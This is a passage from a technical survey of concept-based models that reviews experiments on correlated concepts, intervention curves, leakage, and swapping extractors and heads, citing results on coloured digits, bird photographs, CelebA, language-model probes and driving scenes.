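Designers of generated data can also choose how often two concepts occur together. They can then train the same model at several levels of correlation to find out when it stops telling the concepts apart. The result depends on the test data, because a model that guesses one concept from the other will still score well if the concepts are as strongly correlated in testing as in training.

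### Coloured digits

In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) varied the correlation between digit and colour in coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten colours. The concepts are the ten digits and the ten colours, and each digit has one matching colour. They gave a share $q$ of the images the colour that matches their digit and coloured the rest at random. They then trained concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector, with $q$ at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

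Concept accuracy, task accuracy and accuracy after interventions all rose with $q$. Raman and colleagues explain that the colour becomes a second source of information about the digit. Interventions also become more informative, because correcting the colour indirectly reveals the digit.

They report no test in which digit and colour vary independently, so it is unclear whether the gain would remain. When every 7 is green, a model can recognise a 7 by its shape or by its colour and get the same score. If the test images had random colours, a model that used only shape would be as accurate as before, while one that used only colour would get 10% of the digits right.

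*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) shows why low concept error does not rule out a predictor relying on correlated concepts such as colour. If nearly all the red fruit in a data set is circular, and other concepts predict about as well whether the rest is circular, a predictor for "circular" can have low error without using shape.

Raman and colleagues want a model to capture such relationships by giving similar vectors to concepts that occur together, and they criticise CEMs for doing this unreliably. When every digit appeared in its matching colour, only 87% of concepts had their partner's vector as the closest to their own. They also used the relationships during interventions, to fill in uncorrected concepts from corrected ones that often occur with them. On the bird photographs, this improved task accuracy when experts had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concept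 groups.

Inferring a grey tail from grey wings is reasonable if most grey-winged birds have grey tails. But the method will get the exceptions wrong. Such errors could be dangerous in driving, where an exception might be a pedestrian crossing while the traffic light is green for cars.

### A correlation that weakens at test time

In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) weakened the correlation between the label and the background colour at test time, though the background was not a concept. They cut the birds out of their photographs and placed them on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the birds had the background colour assigned to their species. One test set kept this share at 80%, and another reduced it to 30%.

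They compared existing models with their own coop-CBM, whose extractor also learns to predict the species directly. The version in the table adds their concept orthogonal loss, which is meant to separate the concepts. The table shows species accuracy in per cent.

| | Original photographs | Backgrounds match in 80% | Backgrounds match in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 82.3 | 86.9 | 27.7 |
| Joint CBM | 80.1 | 83.6 | 32.9 |
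| CEM | 82.5 | 84.0 | 34.0 |
| Coop-CBM with concept orthogonal loss | 84.1 | 85.8 | 36.2 |

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou emphasise that the concept-based models did better than the black box when the correlation weakened, but those in the table still lost about 50 points of accuracy, compared with 59 for the black box. If each species had its own colour, a model that used only the background would get about 80% on the first test set and 30% on the second. The results are close to these figures, so the models probably relied on the background for most of their predictions. While the correlation held, the coloured backgrounds improved accuracy by only two to five points, and some of that may have come from removing the clutter around the birds.

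The researchers report only label accuracy for this test, so we can't tell whether the concept predictions also followed the background. Breaking a correlation doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. On CLEVR-Hans3, where certain shapes and colours occur together only in training, Tiwari and colleagues' model lost about one point of accuracy when it had concept labels for 5% of the images.

### Finding known concepts in language models

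Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied correlation more systematically, but in models that had already been trained. They tested whether common interpretability methods could find known concepts in the internal activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled as active, present, positive and about science.

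To correlate two concepts, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, the researchers changed the mix of sentences used to train the interpretability methods. The language models themselves stayed fixed. The methods were of two main kinds:

- A linear probe learns from concept labels to predict a concept from the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder learns without concept labels to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one sentence. The study included several designs. One of them, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences, on the assumption that only a few concepts change between them.

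For each concept, the researchers found the feature most strongly correlated with it on the test sentences. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average of these correlations, and it is 1 if every concept has a perfectly correlated feature.

The MCC of probes and of one autoencoder design, SpADE, stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between the concepts and then fell. The MCC of sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady up to 1.0. Probes still had the highest MCC up to a correlation of about 0.9, because they started from a higher level.

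The result at 1.0 is surprising. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, although a few counterexamples are enough in theory. The sparse shift autoencoder makes such an assumption, but the sampling may also explain the result. In the scheme the researchers describe, sentiment stays evenly distributed in the other three domains. If the four domains are equally common and every science sentence is positive, the Pearson correlation between "science" and "positive" is only 0.58. A higher correlation requires further changes to the mix, and the researchers say only that they chose the closest match to their target. If some positive sentences about other subjects remained at 1.0, the two concepts were still distinguishable.

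The language models had also been trained on ordinary text, where plenty of writing about science is neutral or negative, so their activations could separate the concepts before the experiment began. An extractor trained from scratch on correlated images has no such advantage, and we shouldn't assume that it would also separate the concepts at a correlation of 0.5.

#### Changing one feature at a time

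Most autoencoder features responded to a single concept, as measured by the DCI disentanglement score, but each concept was spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then increased the feature most correlated with a concept and measured the effect on all the concepts in the model's final layer. They calculated selectivity as the effect on the intended concept value divided by the sum of the effects on the values of the other concepts.

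Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84 when the correlation in the training data was 0.1, and between 0.29 and 0.67 when it was 0.9. In every case, then, the unintended effects added up to more than the intended one, though each sum covers seven to nine other concept values, so the individual effects could be smaller. Correlated training data can't be the main cause of these side effects, since they were about as large when the correlation was only 0.1. Evidently, changing a feature that responds to one concept can still influence several.

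### Forcing concepts apart

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) add a penalty that keeps the concept activation vectors (CAVs) of correlated concepts separate. A CAV is a direction in a network's activations that points from images without a concept to images with it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, beards and neckties often occur together, so their CAVs point in similar directions.

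This can happen even if the network stores the two concepts separately. Suppose it records beards and neckties on two perpendicular axes, each with a value of 0 or 1. Half of the photographs show a beard, half show a necktie, and 80% show both or neither. On average, photographs with beards are then 1 higher on the beard axis than those without, and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 higher on the necktie axis. The direction from the average without a concept to the average with it is (1, 0.6) for beards and (0.6, 1) for neckties. The cosine similarity of these directions is 0.88, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Moving a photograph's representation in the beard direction would therefore also move it toward having a necktie.

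Erogullari and colleagues fit all the directions together and penalise any that are not at right angles:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

$L_{\mathrm{CAV}}$ measures how well the directions fit their concepts. The rows of $C$ are the directions, so $CC^\top$ contains their cosine similarities, and the penalty is zero when the directions are all orthogonal to each other. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

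They tested the method on CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. In FunnyBirds, they gave 70% of the birds with a particular beak a matching tail and divided the rest equally among the other tails. In both data sets, the directions ended up almost exactly at right angles to each other, while the average AUC for recognising the concepts fell only slightly.

The separated directions were also more useful for editing. When the researchers moved a face in the ordinary "necktie" direction, a moustache and glasses could also appear, but the separated direction added the necktie with much less effect on other features. They also added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair learned to rely on it. Half of the photographs with a timestamp also had a white box, compared with 10% of the rest. Removing the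 ordinary timestamp direction reduced accuracy on clean photographs, presumably because it removed useful information too. When they removed the separated direction instead, the classifier did well on both clean photographs and photographs with timestamps.

#### A penalty tested on duplicated concepts

The concept orthogonal loss of Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou works differently, despite its name. It applies to the vector that the extractor computes for a whole image just before it predicts the concepts:

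$$L_{\mathrm{COL}} = (1-d_1) + \lambda\,|d_2|$$

For each concept, $d_1$ sums the cosine similarities between images with the same value of the concept, and $d_2$ sums those between images with different values. Training raises $d_1$ and moves $d_2$ towards zero. If two birds have the same wing colour but different tails, the loss pulls their vectors together because of the wings and apart because of the tails. The researchers acknowledge this conflict for images that share some concepts.

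On the bird photographs, the loss raised the concept accuracy of a joint CBM from 93.2% to 96.4% and that of a CEM from 94.8% to 97.0%. The oracle impurity score was 0.14 for coop-CBM with the loss, compared with 0.19 for a joint CBM. These two models also differ in architecture, and since the impurity score partly measures ordinary concept errors, some of the improvement may only reflect higher concept accuracy.

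To test the loss on highly correlated concepts, the researchers duplicated 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the concept list. Species accuracy was 83.9%, 83.7%, 83.2% and 83.4%, compared with 84.1% without duplicates. They conclude that concept correlation has little effect on the method. However, the loss compares images with each other, not concepts, so duplicating a concept only repeats its terms in $d_1$ and $d_2$. Duplicating the whole list doubles both sums, which amounts to giving the penalty more weight. Two copies of a concept also always have the same correct value, so there is nothing to separate. The test therefore doesn't show how the loss affects concepts that differ but usually occur together.

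#### The cost of separation

If two concepts really are related, the harm done by the penalty depends on what it separates. Directions at right angles can still give correlated scores. In the example, the beard and necktie scores read from the two separate axes agree in 80% of the photographs, exactly as the true concepts do. Separating the directions does no harm when the network stores the concepts at right angles.

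Separating the concept directions in CelebA made some concepts easier to recognise and others harder. "Pale Skin" gained the most and "Young" lost the most. With a large $\alpha$, the average AUC dropped sharply, because directions can be at right angles without representing the right concepts. Moderate values, from 0.0001 to 1, gave near-perfect separation without this drop.

Some of the drop in AUC for "Young" may occur because the separated direction no longer uses attributes correlated with age. If the ordinary direction partly detects grey hair or glasses, it will recognise age better in photographs where these attributes are related to age. Separation removes that advantage, but the new direction might work better on people whose hair or glasses don't match their age group. To find out, researchers would need to test both directions on photographs where these attributes are not correlated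 with age.

Penalising correlation between the scores themselves necessarily limits concept accuracy when the concepts are correlated. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts are each present in half of the frames and agree in 80% of them. If the model's two outputs must be uncorrelated but still report each concept half of the time, they can agree in only 50% of frames. At least one output must be wrong in at least 30% of frames, so mean concept accuracy can't exceed 85%. Such a penalty makes sense only if the correlation is an accident of the training data that won't be present when people use the model.

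### Examining correlated concepts together

A different approach leaves the model unchanged and accounts for correlation when measuring which concepts the model uses. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that probes and CAVs mislead because they examine one concept at a time. If pedestrians usually cross at red lights, a probe can predict pedestrians from a layer that encodes only red lights.

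The ICON method divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the annotated concepts and the outcome. It first uses partial least squares to find combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it ranks the concepts by weight. It assigns the highest-ranked concept all the variance that concept can explain, then assigns the next concept any additional variance it can explain, and so on. The remaining variance counts as unexplained.

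The following example illustrates this for two concepts with a correlation of 0.6. For simplicity, it omits the outcome and uses a layer with a single activation that depends only on these two concepts.

| What the activation depends on | Red light examined alone | Pedestrian examined alone | ICON: red light | ICON: pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 100% | 36% | 100% | 0% |
| Both, red light very slightly more | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

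In the top row, ICON correctly gives the pedestrian concept no credit. In the bottom row, each concept uniquely explains 20% of the variance, and the remaining 60% is shared. ICON assigns all the shared variance to the red light because its weight is slightly larger. If the other concept's weight were slightly larger instead, the figures would swap. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to attribute shared variance, and they chose this convention to reduce false alarms. ICON therefore doesn't report the shared variance separately, and a low share doesn't prove that the model makes little use of a concept.

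#### Tests with known shortcuts

The researchers first tested ICON on simulated images in which 85 of 100 concepts had no effect on the network's activations. They gave some of these irrelevant concepts a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with a concept that did have an effect. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the importance that probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts by 8 to 12, but hardly changed the importance that ICON assigned to them. In the last layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22 (where 0 is a perfect match with the true importances and 1 is complete disagreement), compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. In the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

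They then trained skin-cancer classifiers on photographs, adding an artificial microscope border to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. The share ICON assigned to the border in the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the classifiers came to depend on the border. They also tested the classifier trained without the border on nine test sets in which the border's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the border in the last two layers stayed below 1% on every test set, while the probe's share reached 12%.

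In a test on brain scans, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The probe pointed to sex, drinking and several health-related concepts, but ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. Retraining the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated reduced accuracy to 53.3%, which supports ICON's attribution.

In the simulations and the skin-cancer audits, the concepts whose correlation the researchers varied had no effect on the model. ICON's convention suits this case best, because the shared variance belongs to the other concept. The tests are less informative about a model that uses two correlated concepts, as in the bottom row of the table. ICON also detects only linear relationships, so some of a concept's influence may be counted in the unexplained share.

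### Strong correlation and missing combinations

Most of these experiments describe the relationship between two concepts with a single number, such as a correlation or a matching rate. The proofs about concept mappings depend on something else, namely whether each combination occurs at all. Two data sets can have the same correlation and differ in this respect:

| Scene | Data set A | Data set B |
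|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 37.5% |
| Red light only | 10% | 25% |
| Pedestrian only | 10% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | 37.5% |

The correlation between red lights and pedestrians is 0.6 in both data sets. An extractor that detects pedestrians only at red lights would be wrong in 10% of the frames in data set A and none in data set B, so training on concept labels discourages it only in data set A.

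In the coloured digits, raising $q$ from 80% to 100% both strengthens the correlation and removes pairs from the data. At 80%, the 60,000 training images still include about 120 examples of each mismatched digit and colour, but at 100% all 90 mismatched pairs disappear. If a model behaves differently at 100%, either change could be the cause. The language-model experiment has the same problem between 0.9 and 1.0, and it is unclear which sentences remained at 1.0. In FunnyBirds, a matching rate of 70% leaves every combination of beak and tail in the data, whereas a duplicated concept can never differ from its original.

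Researchers could separate the effects by training the same extractor on data sets like A and B and testing it on frames that show only a pedestrian. They could also make the rare scenes in data set A steadily rarer, without removing them, to see how many examples the extractor needs. None of these studies makes either comparison. The EvenOdd experiments leave out combinations entirely, but don't include a version in which those combinations are merely rare.

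## Tests that correct concepts or exchange parts of a trained model

Researchers can also test a trained model by changing one part of it and seeing how its predicted labels change. They either replace predicted concepts with the true values or connect the extractor from one training run to the head from another. Both tests can show that the head depends on something other than the named concepts, even when task accuracy is perfect.

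### Intervention curves

To draw an intervention curve, an evaluator replaces predicted concepts with their true values one at a time, recomputes the labels after each correction and plots task accuracy against the number of corrections. The curve starts at the model's normal task accuracy. In an ordinary CBM, it ends at the head's accuracy on true concepts, because correcting every concept removes the extractor from the calculation. A model whose head is a correct fixed rule therefore ends at 100%, however bad its extractor is.

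The middle of the curve depends on both parts. The table gives the accuracy of the stop decision on the 100 annotated frames used earlier. Of these, 20 show only a red light, 10 only a pedestrian, 5 both and 65 neither.

| Model | No corrections | Red light corrected | Pedestrian corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged extractor, correct rule | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped extractor, correct rule | 100% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
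| Merged extractor, head that uses only the red-light score | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

In the frames with only a pedestrian, the merged extractor misses the pedestrian but predicts a red light that isn't there, so the car stops. Correcting the red light alone removes the only reason to stop. Even when the head is right, correcting a concept can therefore make the task prediction worse if the concept's error was compensating for another error.

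If task accuracy falls as concepts are corrected and stays down, this suggests a problem in the head. The usual explanation is leakage, in which the head uses extra information in the concept scores that a correction erases. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested a jointly trained CBM on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using only a tenth of the 85 concepts. Its task accuracy fell from 76% with its own concept scores to about 61% with the true values. Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores, CTL and ICL, predict such losses moderately well.

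Noisy annotations can also make a curve fall. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) trained a bottleneck on the bird photographs using each image's original attribute labels, which contain many mistakes. Replacing the predicted attributes with these labels lowered species accuracy from 47% to 37%. The head had been trained on the same attribute labels, and the loss on species prediction never reached the concept outputs. The extractor had probably learned which attributes a species usually has, which was more useful for identifying the species than one annotator's labels for a single photograph.

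A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the head may not use the concepts or the predictions may already have been right. *Measuring What Matters* found another cause in ProbCBM, a model that replaces a corrected concept with one of two learned vectors, for "present" or "absent". ProbCBM trains these vectors to match its concept detector, so they end up nearly identical for a concept that the detector can't recognise. Correcting that concept then gives the head almost no information.

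Although most papers treat a rising curve as a good sign, it shows only that the head can use true concept values, not that the extractor supplies them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* demonstrates this with an ordinary network that had no concept loss. During training, the author overwrote 22 of its neurons with true attribute values and penalised wrong species labels. The network's curve then rose, although the neurons' own mean AUC for the attributes was only 80.8%, compared with 93.9% for an independently trained CBM. The same training produced rising curves in several leaky models that had not responded to corrections before.

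The slope doesn't measure leakage either. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on surplus information to CBMs, and the accuracy of these models rose with every group of concepts corrected. Hard CBMs, which leak little, started at a far lower accuracy and gained slowly from the first few corrections.

### Wrong corrections as a control

Zabounidis and colleagues proposed deliberately wrong interventions for models with a side channel, because the head may get concept information from the channel instead of the concept scores. They compared three ways of separating the channel from the concepts: a penalty on correlation, a whitening step that makes the outputs uncorrelated, and a penalty on estimated mutual information, which also covers non-linear dependence. They then gave the head true concepts, concepts from a randomly chosen image, or random side-channel values.

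The next table shows species accuracy on the bird photographs, this time with cleaned-up attributes that are the same for every bird of a species.

| | No change | True concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Side channel, no separation | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
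| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Zabounidis and colleagues conclude from the second row that correct interventions are not enough. True concepts raised accuracy by 14 points, which suggests that the model uses its concepts, but concepts from the wrong bird lowered it by only 4. A plausible explanation is that the head adds up the evidence from the concepts and the side channel. Correct concepts would then decide between species that the side channel already scores about equally high, while concepts from an unrelated bird couldn't outweigh the side channel.

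The attributes are enough to identify the species, so a head that used only them would be no more accurate than chance if given random ones. The mutual-information penalty came closest to this, with 19% accuracy on random attributes, and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. Whitening and the correlation penalty left the head far more dependent on the side channel, presumably because uncorrelated variables can still carry the same information. Disentangling helps here, but how much depends heavily on which kind of dependence the method removes.

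Later papers use similar controls. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that correcting concepts raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, from 81.74% to 87.06%. The corrections fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and changed 2.7% of the right ones. When the researchers scrambled which concept each correction applied to, accuracy was 81.08%, slightly below the starting figure, so the gain depended on correcting the right concepts. On the bird photographs, scrambled corrections left accuracy at 53.5%, well below the result with the right ones.

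*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also tests both correct and incorrect concepts. Its own model, LDCBM, gained more from correct concepts than a concept embedding model (CEM) did, and lost more from incorrect ones. The paper calls this responsiveness and doesn't claim to have measured leakage, since a bottleneck with more capacity could produce the same pattern.

### Correcting one of several correlated concepts

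When someone overwrites one concept score in an ordinary CBM, the other scores stay the same. In the earlier example, a van hides both the traffic light and the crossing, and the two hazards, a red light and a pedestrian, are both present or both absent in 80% of cases. If a passenger reports that the light is red, the probability of a pedestrian should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but the model leaves it at 0.5. As *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes, correlated concepts may therefore require several interventions.

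If the two hazards always appeared together in training, correcting only one can also create a combination that the head was never trained on, such as a red light without a pedestrian. The curve may then dip after the first correction and recover after the second, even without leakage.

Several methods pass a correction on to the other concepts:

- *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) computes the joint probability of the label and the remaining concepts, given the corrected ones.
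- *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. The updated values also help to choose the next question, since there is less reason to ask about a close relative of a concept that someone has just confirmed.
- *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) represents the concept scores by a multivariate normal distribution. If two scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.6, raising one by 2 raises the expected value of the other by 1.2.

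*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines the last approach with a side channel. On the bird photographs with an incomplete attribute list, the model's accuracy exceeded 90% once all the listed attributes were correct, and it outperformed a CEM when only a few were. Passing corrections on to other concepts also raised its mean concept AUC above the CEM's. On the animal photographs, concept AUC fell slightly after the first corrections before recovering, so some of the inferred changes must have made predictions of other concepts worse.

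These methods make better use of each answer but make the curve harder to interpret as a test of the head. Accuracy may rise after a correction because the head uses that concept, or because the correction also changed other concepts. These methods can also get exceptions to the usual correlations wrong, as can the method of Raman and colleagues.

### Leakage poisoning

The animal experiment used clean photographs, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested expert corrections to the concepts of degraded images, such as a grainy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. In an ordinary CBM, each correction inserts a constant, so the image has no influence once every concept has been corrected. In a CEM, the vector that a correction selects still depends on the degraded image, so unfamiliar information stays in the bottleneck and can worsen the label prediction. The researchers call this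 effect leakage poisoning.

They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 143 concepts labelled by an automated tool. With every concept corrected, the CBM correctly classified 89.3% of clean images and 89.3% of images with random specks. The CEM's accuracy was 90.6% on clean images and 75.3% on noisy ones. Corrections had raised its accuracy on noisy images from 32.9%, but it was still 14 points below the CBM, a simpler model given the same corrections.

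The paper proposes a minimum standard for such cases, bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts $S$ to the values $c_S$, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those values:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\,p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x, c_S)\,\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\,p(y \mid c_S)\,\big]$$

A model that ignored the image after a correction could meet this standard, but it would lose information that an incomplete concept list doesn't cover. The researchers' own model, MixCEM, tries to keep this information only when the image looks familiar. It represents concept $i$ by a fixed vector $\bar c_i$ plus an image-dependent one $r_i(x)$, which it shrinks when the concept prediction $\hat p_i$ is uncertain:

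$$\bar c_i + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

$H$ is the entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.5, the second term disappears, and at 0.9 it keeps 53% of its size. MixCEM is also trained to predict labels from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone.

On celebrity photographs with 256 classes and only six concepts, MixCEM's accuracy with all six concepts correct was 69.2% on clean images and 62.5% on noisy ones. ProbCBM, which discards the extra information and inserts fixed vectors when concepts are corrected, had 63.0% on both. MixCEM fell short of the minimum standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on the celebrity photographs, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels.

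The entropy term works because specks make the concept predictions uncertain. But a model can also be confidently wrong, for instance when a familiar bird appears against the background of another species. The term would then reduce the misleading information very little.

### When people make the corrections

Nearly all intervention curves use stored annotations instead of a person's corrections. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* tested 705 people in two studies. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other assigned photographs to one of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items. The model used six concepts and classified eight of the ten items correctly.

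| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| How often people changed a wrong concept | 22% | 33% |
| How often people changed a right concept | 9% | 5% |

The first four rows give the participants' accuracy. The group with editable concepts, as a whole, did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the label in either study. In the sparrow study, people were right in 88% of the trials in which they edited a concept and 79% of the trials in which they didn't. In the email study, the figures were 82% and 83%.

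The last two rows may explain the difference. If the model had detected 80% of the concepts correctly in both studies, 62% of the edits to email concepts would have replaced a correct value with a wrong one, compared with 38% for the sparrows. People can see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but they may reasonably disagree about whether an email creates time pressure.

More than a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy in the sparrow study to 86%, significantly better than with labels alone (p = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the original, because people who chose to edit may also have been more careful. Against this concern, the paper reports that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. In both studies, the people who edited concepts rated the model as less able to outperform a human novice.

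In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's task accuracy mostly did not improve, and it fell in the study with experts. It improved only when laypeople corrected a deliberately inaccurate model. Participants made only two or three interventions on average, so these results show only the effect of the first few interventions.

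### Exchanging extractors and heads

An exchange test needs several models that share a list of concepts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the models independently and then connect the extractor of run $b$ to the head of run $a$. They compare the result with the accuracy of run $a$'s original pair, using the swap drop $\Delta$ and the relative retention $\rho$:

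$$\Delta_{b\to a} = \mathrm{Acc}_{a\to a} - \mathrm{Acc}_{b\to a}, \qquad \rho_{b\to a} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{b\to a}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{a\to a}}$$

Suppose two runs both merge the hazards, but one activates its "red light" output for either hazard and the other activates its "pedestrian" output. Each head uses only the output that its own run activates. Both models are right in all 100 frames. After an exchange, each head receives an output that never changes, so the car always goes, which is right in 65 frames. The swap drop is 35 points and the retention is 0.65.

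The researchers first used drawings of a single shape that varied in colour, size and position. With ten concepts and five classes, they trained five models for each value of the concept weight λ.

| λ | Own head | Another run's head | Agreement with true concepts | Head given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

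At the lowest λ, the models still classified nearly every drawing correctly, but after an exchange their accuracy on the five classes fell to chance. Their concept accuracy was 51.6%, which the paper describes as chance but is below the 60% that answering "absent" every time would give. Each drawing has exactly four of the ten concepts (one shape, one colour, one size and one position). Accuracy after an exchange varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain that each run learns its own arrangement of the concepts, and that a few arrangements match by luck.

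The result was the opposite on the bird photographs. With all 112 attributes labelled and λ at 1, the joint models' accuracy was 70.7% with their own heads and 70.2% with heads from other runs, a drop of 0.49 points and a retention of about 99%. One of the five extractors was weaker than the rest. Connecting it to the first run's head lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and the reverse exchange raised it by 3.6. Both differences came from the quality of the extractor, so the average over all 20 pairs is more reliable than any single pair.

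#### Permutation tests

If some species have more attributes than others, a head might also classify them by how many concepts are present, regardless of which ones. To check this, the researchers scrambled the true concepts given to each head in two ways. One test moved every concept to a different input. The other shuffled each concept's values among the photographs, which keeps the concept equally common but breaks up its combinations with the others. Across 1,000 permutations of each kind, the heads' average accuracy was about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species, compared with 98 to 100% without scrambling.

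This rules out counting as the main strategy, but it is an easy standard to meet with 200 species. It also tests only the head, because it does not use the extractor. Even a correct head would fail the first test on some tasks. For example, if the task is to stop for either a red light or a pedestrian, swapping those two inputs does not change the answer.

#### Training with several heads

As a remedy, the paper trains one extractor with $R = 5$ heads at once:

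$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} L_Y\big(f_r(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x), c\big)$$

Encoding information in a way that only one head can use should then bring the extractor little benefit. But linear heads given the same inputs would converge on the same solution, so the method hides a random 20% of the concept scores from each head at every training step. Another version estimates how reliable each concept is and penalises heads for depending on unreliable ones.

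At λ = 0.1, using several heads raised accuracy after an exchange from 26.1% to 48.6%, and the reliability penalty raised it to 50.5%. At λ = 0.01, the two methods reached only 27.1% and 29.5%. Agreement with the true concepts at λ = 0.1 rose from 56.6% to 62.3%, barely above the 60% obtained by always answering "absent". The parts therefore became easier to exchange, but the concepts became only slightly more accurate. Where labels were available, raising λ to 1 solved both problems.

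#### Codes that every run learns

The exchange test can't detect a wrong code that all the runs share. If both merged extractors had output "red light" for every hazard, the exchange would have changed nothing, although correcting the red-light concept would still have revealed the error. The test is also useless for a neuro-symbolic predictor with a fixed rule, because every run has the same head and exchanging heads has no effect, however wrong the concepts are.

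Concept labels can themselves create a shared code. In an example from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, wings always appear against a blue background, so a detector may learn to use the background. Something similar could happen with the bird data. Its attributes are assigned to the species rather than the individual photograph, according to the decision-support study, so a bird seen from behind may have the label "striped chest". An extractor can predict that label only by inferring the chest from the rest of the bird. All five runs learned from the same labels, so we would expect a swap drop of half a point whether they detect the chest or infer it.

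The runs do differ on some photographs. For one groove-billed ani, the five extractors assigned the concept "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird. Such disagreement identifies a doubtful concept that can't be seen in the average swap drop. Agreement is less informative, as it is with ensembles. If pedestrians appear only at red lights in the data, the extractors may all use the red light to detect pedestrians, and neither an exchange nor a correction will reveal this.

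## Audits on real images

Photographs of streets and birds don't come with true concept labels, so researchers rely on human annotators, who make mistakes. Many concepts also occur together naturally, and experimenters can't remove these correlations. When a predicted concept differs from its annotation, the model or the annotator may be wrong, or the photograph may not show the concept.

### Driving scenes

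In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on about 16,000 dashcam frames from BDD-OIA. The labels record which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right). An object detector turned each frame into 2,048 numbers. A single network predicted all 21 concepts from these numbers, and fixed rules derived the actions from the concepts. The table shows mean F1 scores on the test images, in per cent.

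| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

With action labels only, the ten runs predicted actions almost equally well (a standard deviation of 0.1 points), but their concept scores varied much more (6.2 points). The action labels evidently did not determine the concepts. For some actions, the model predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

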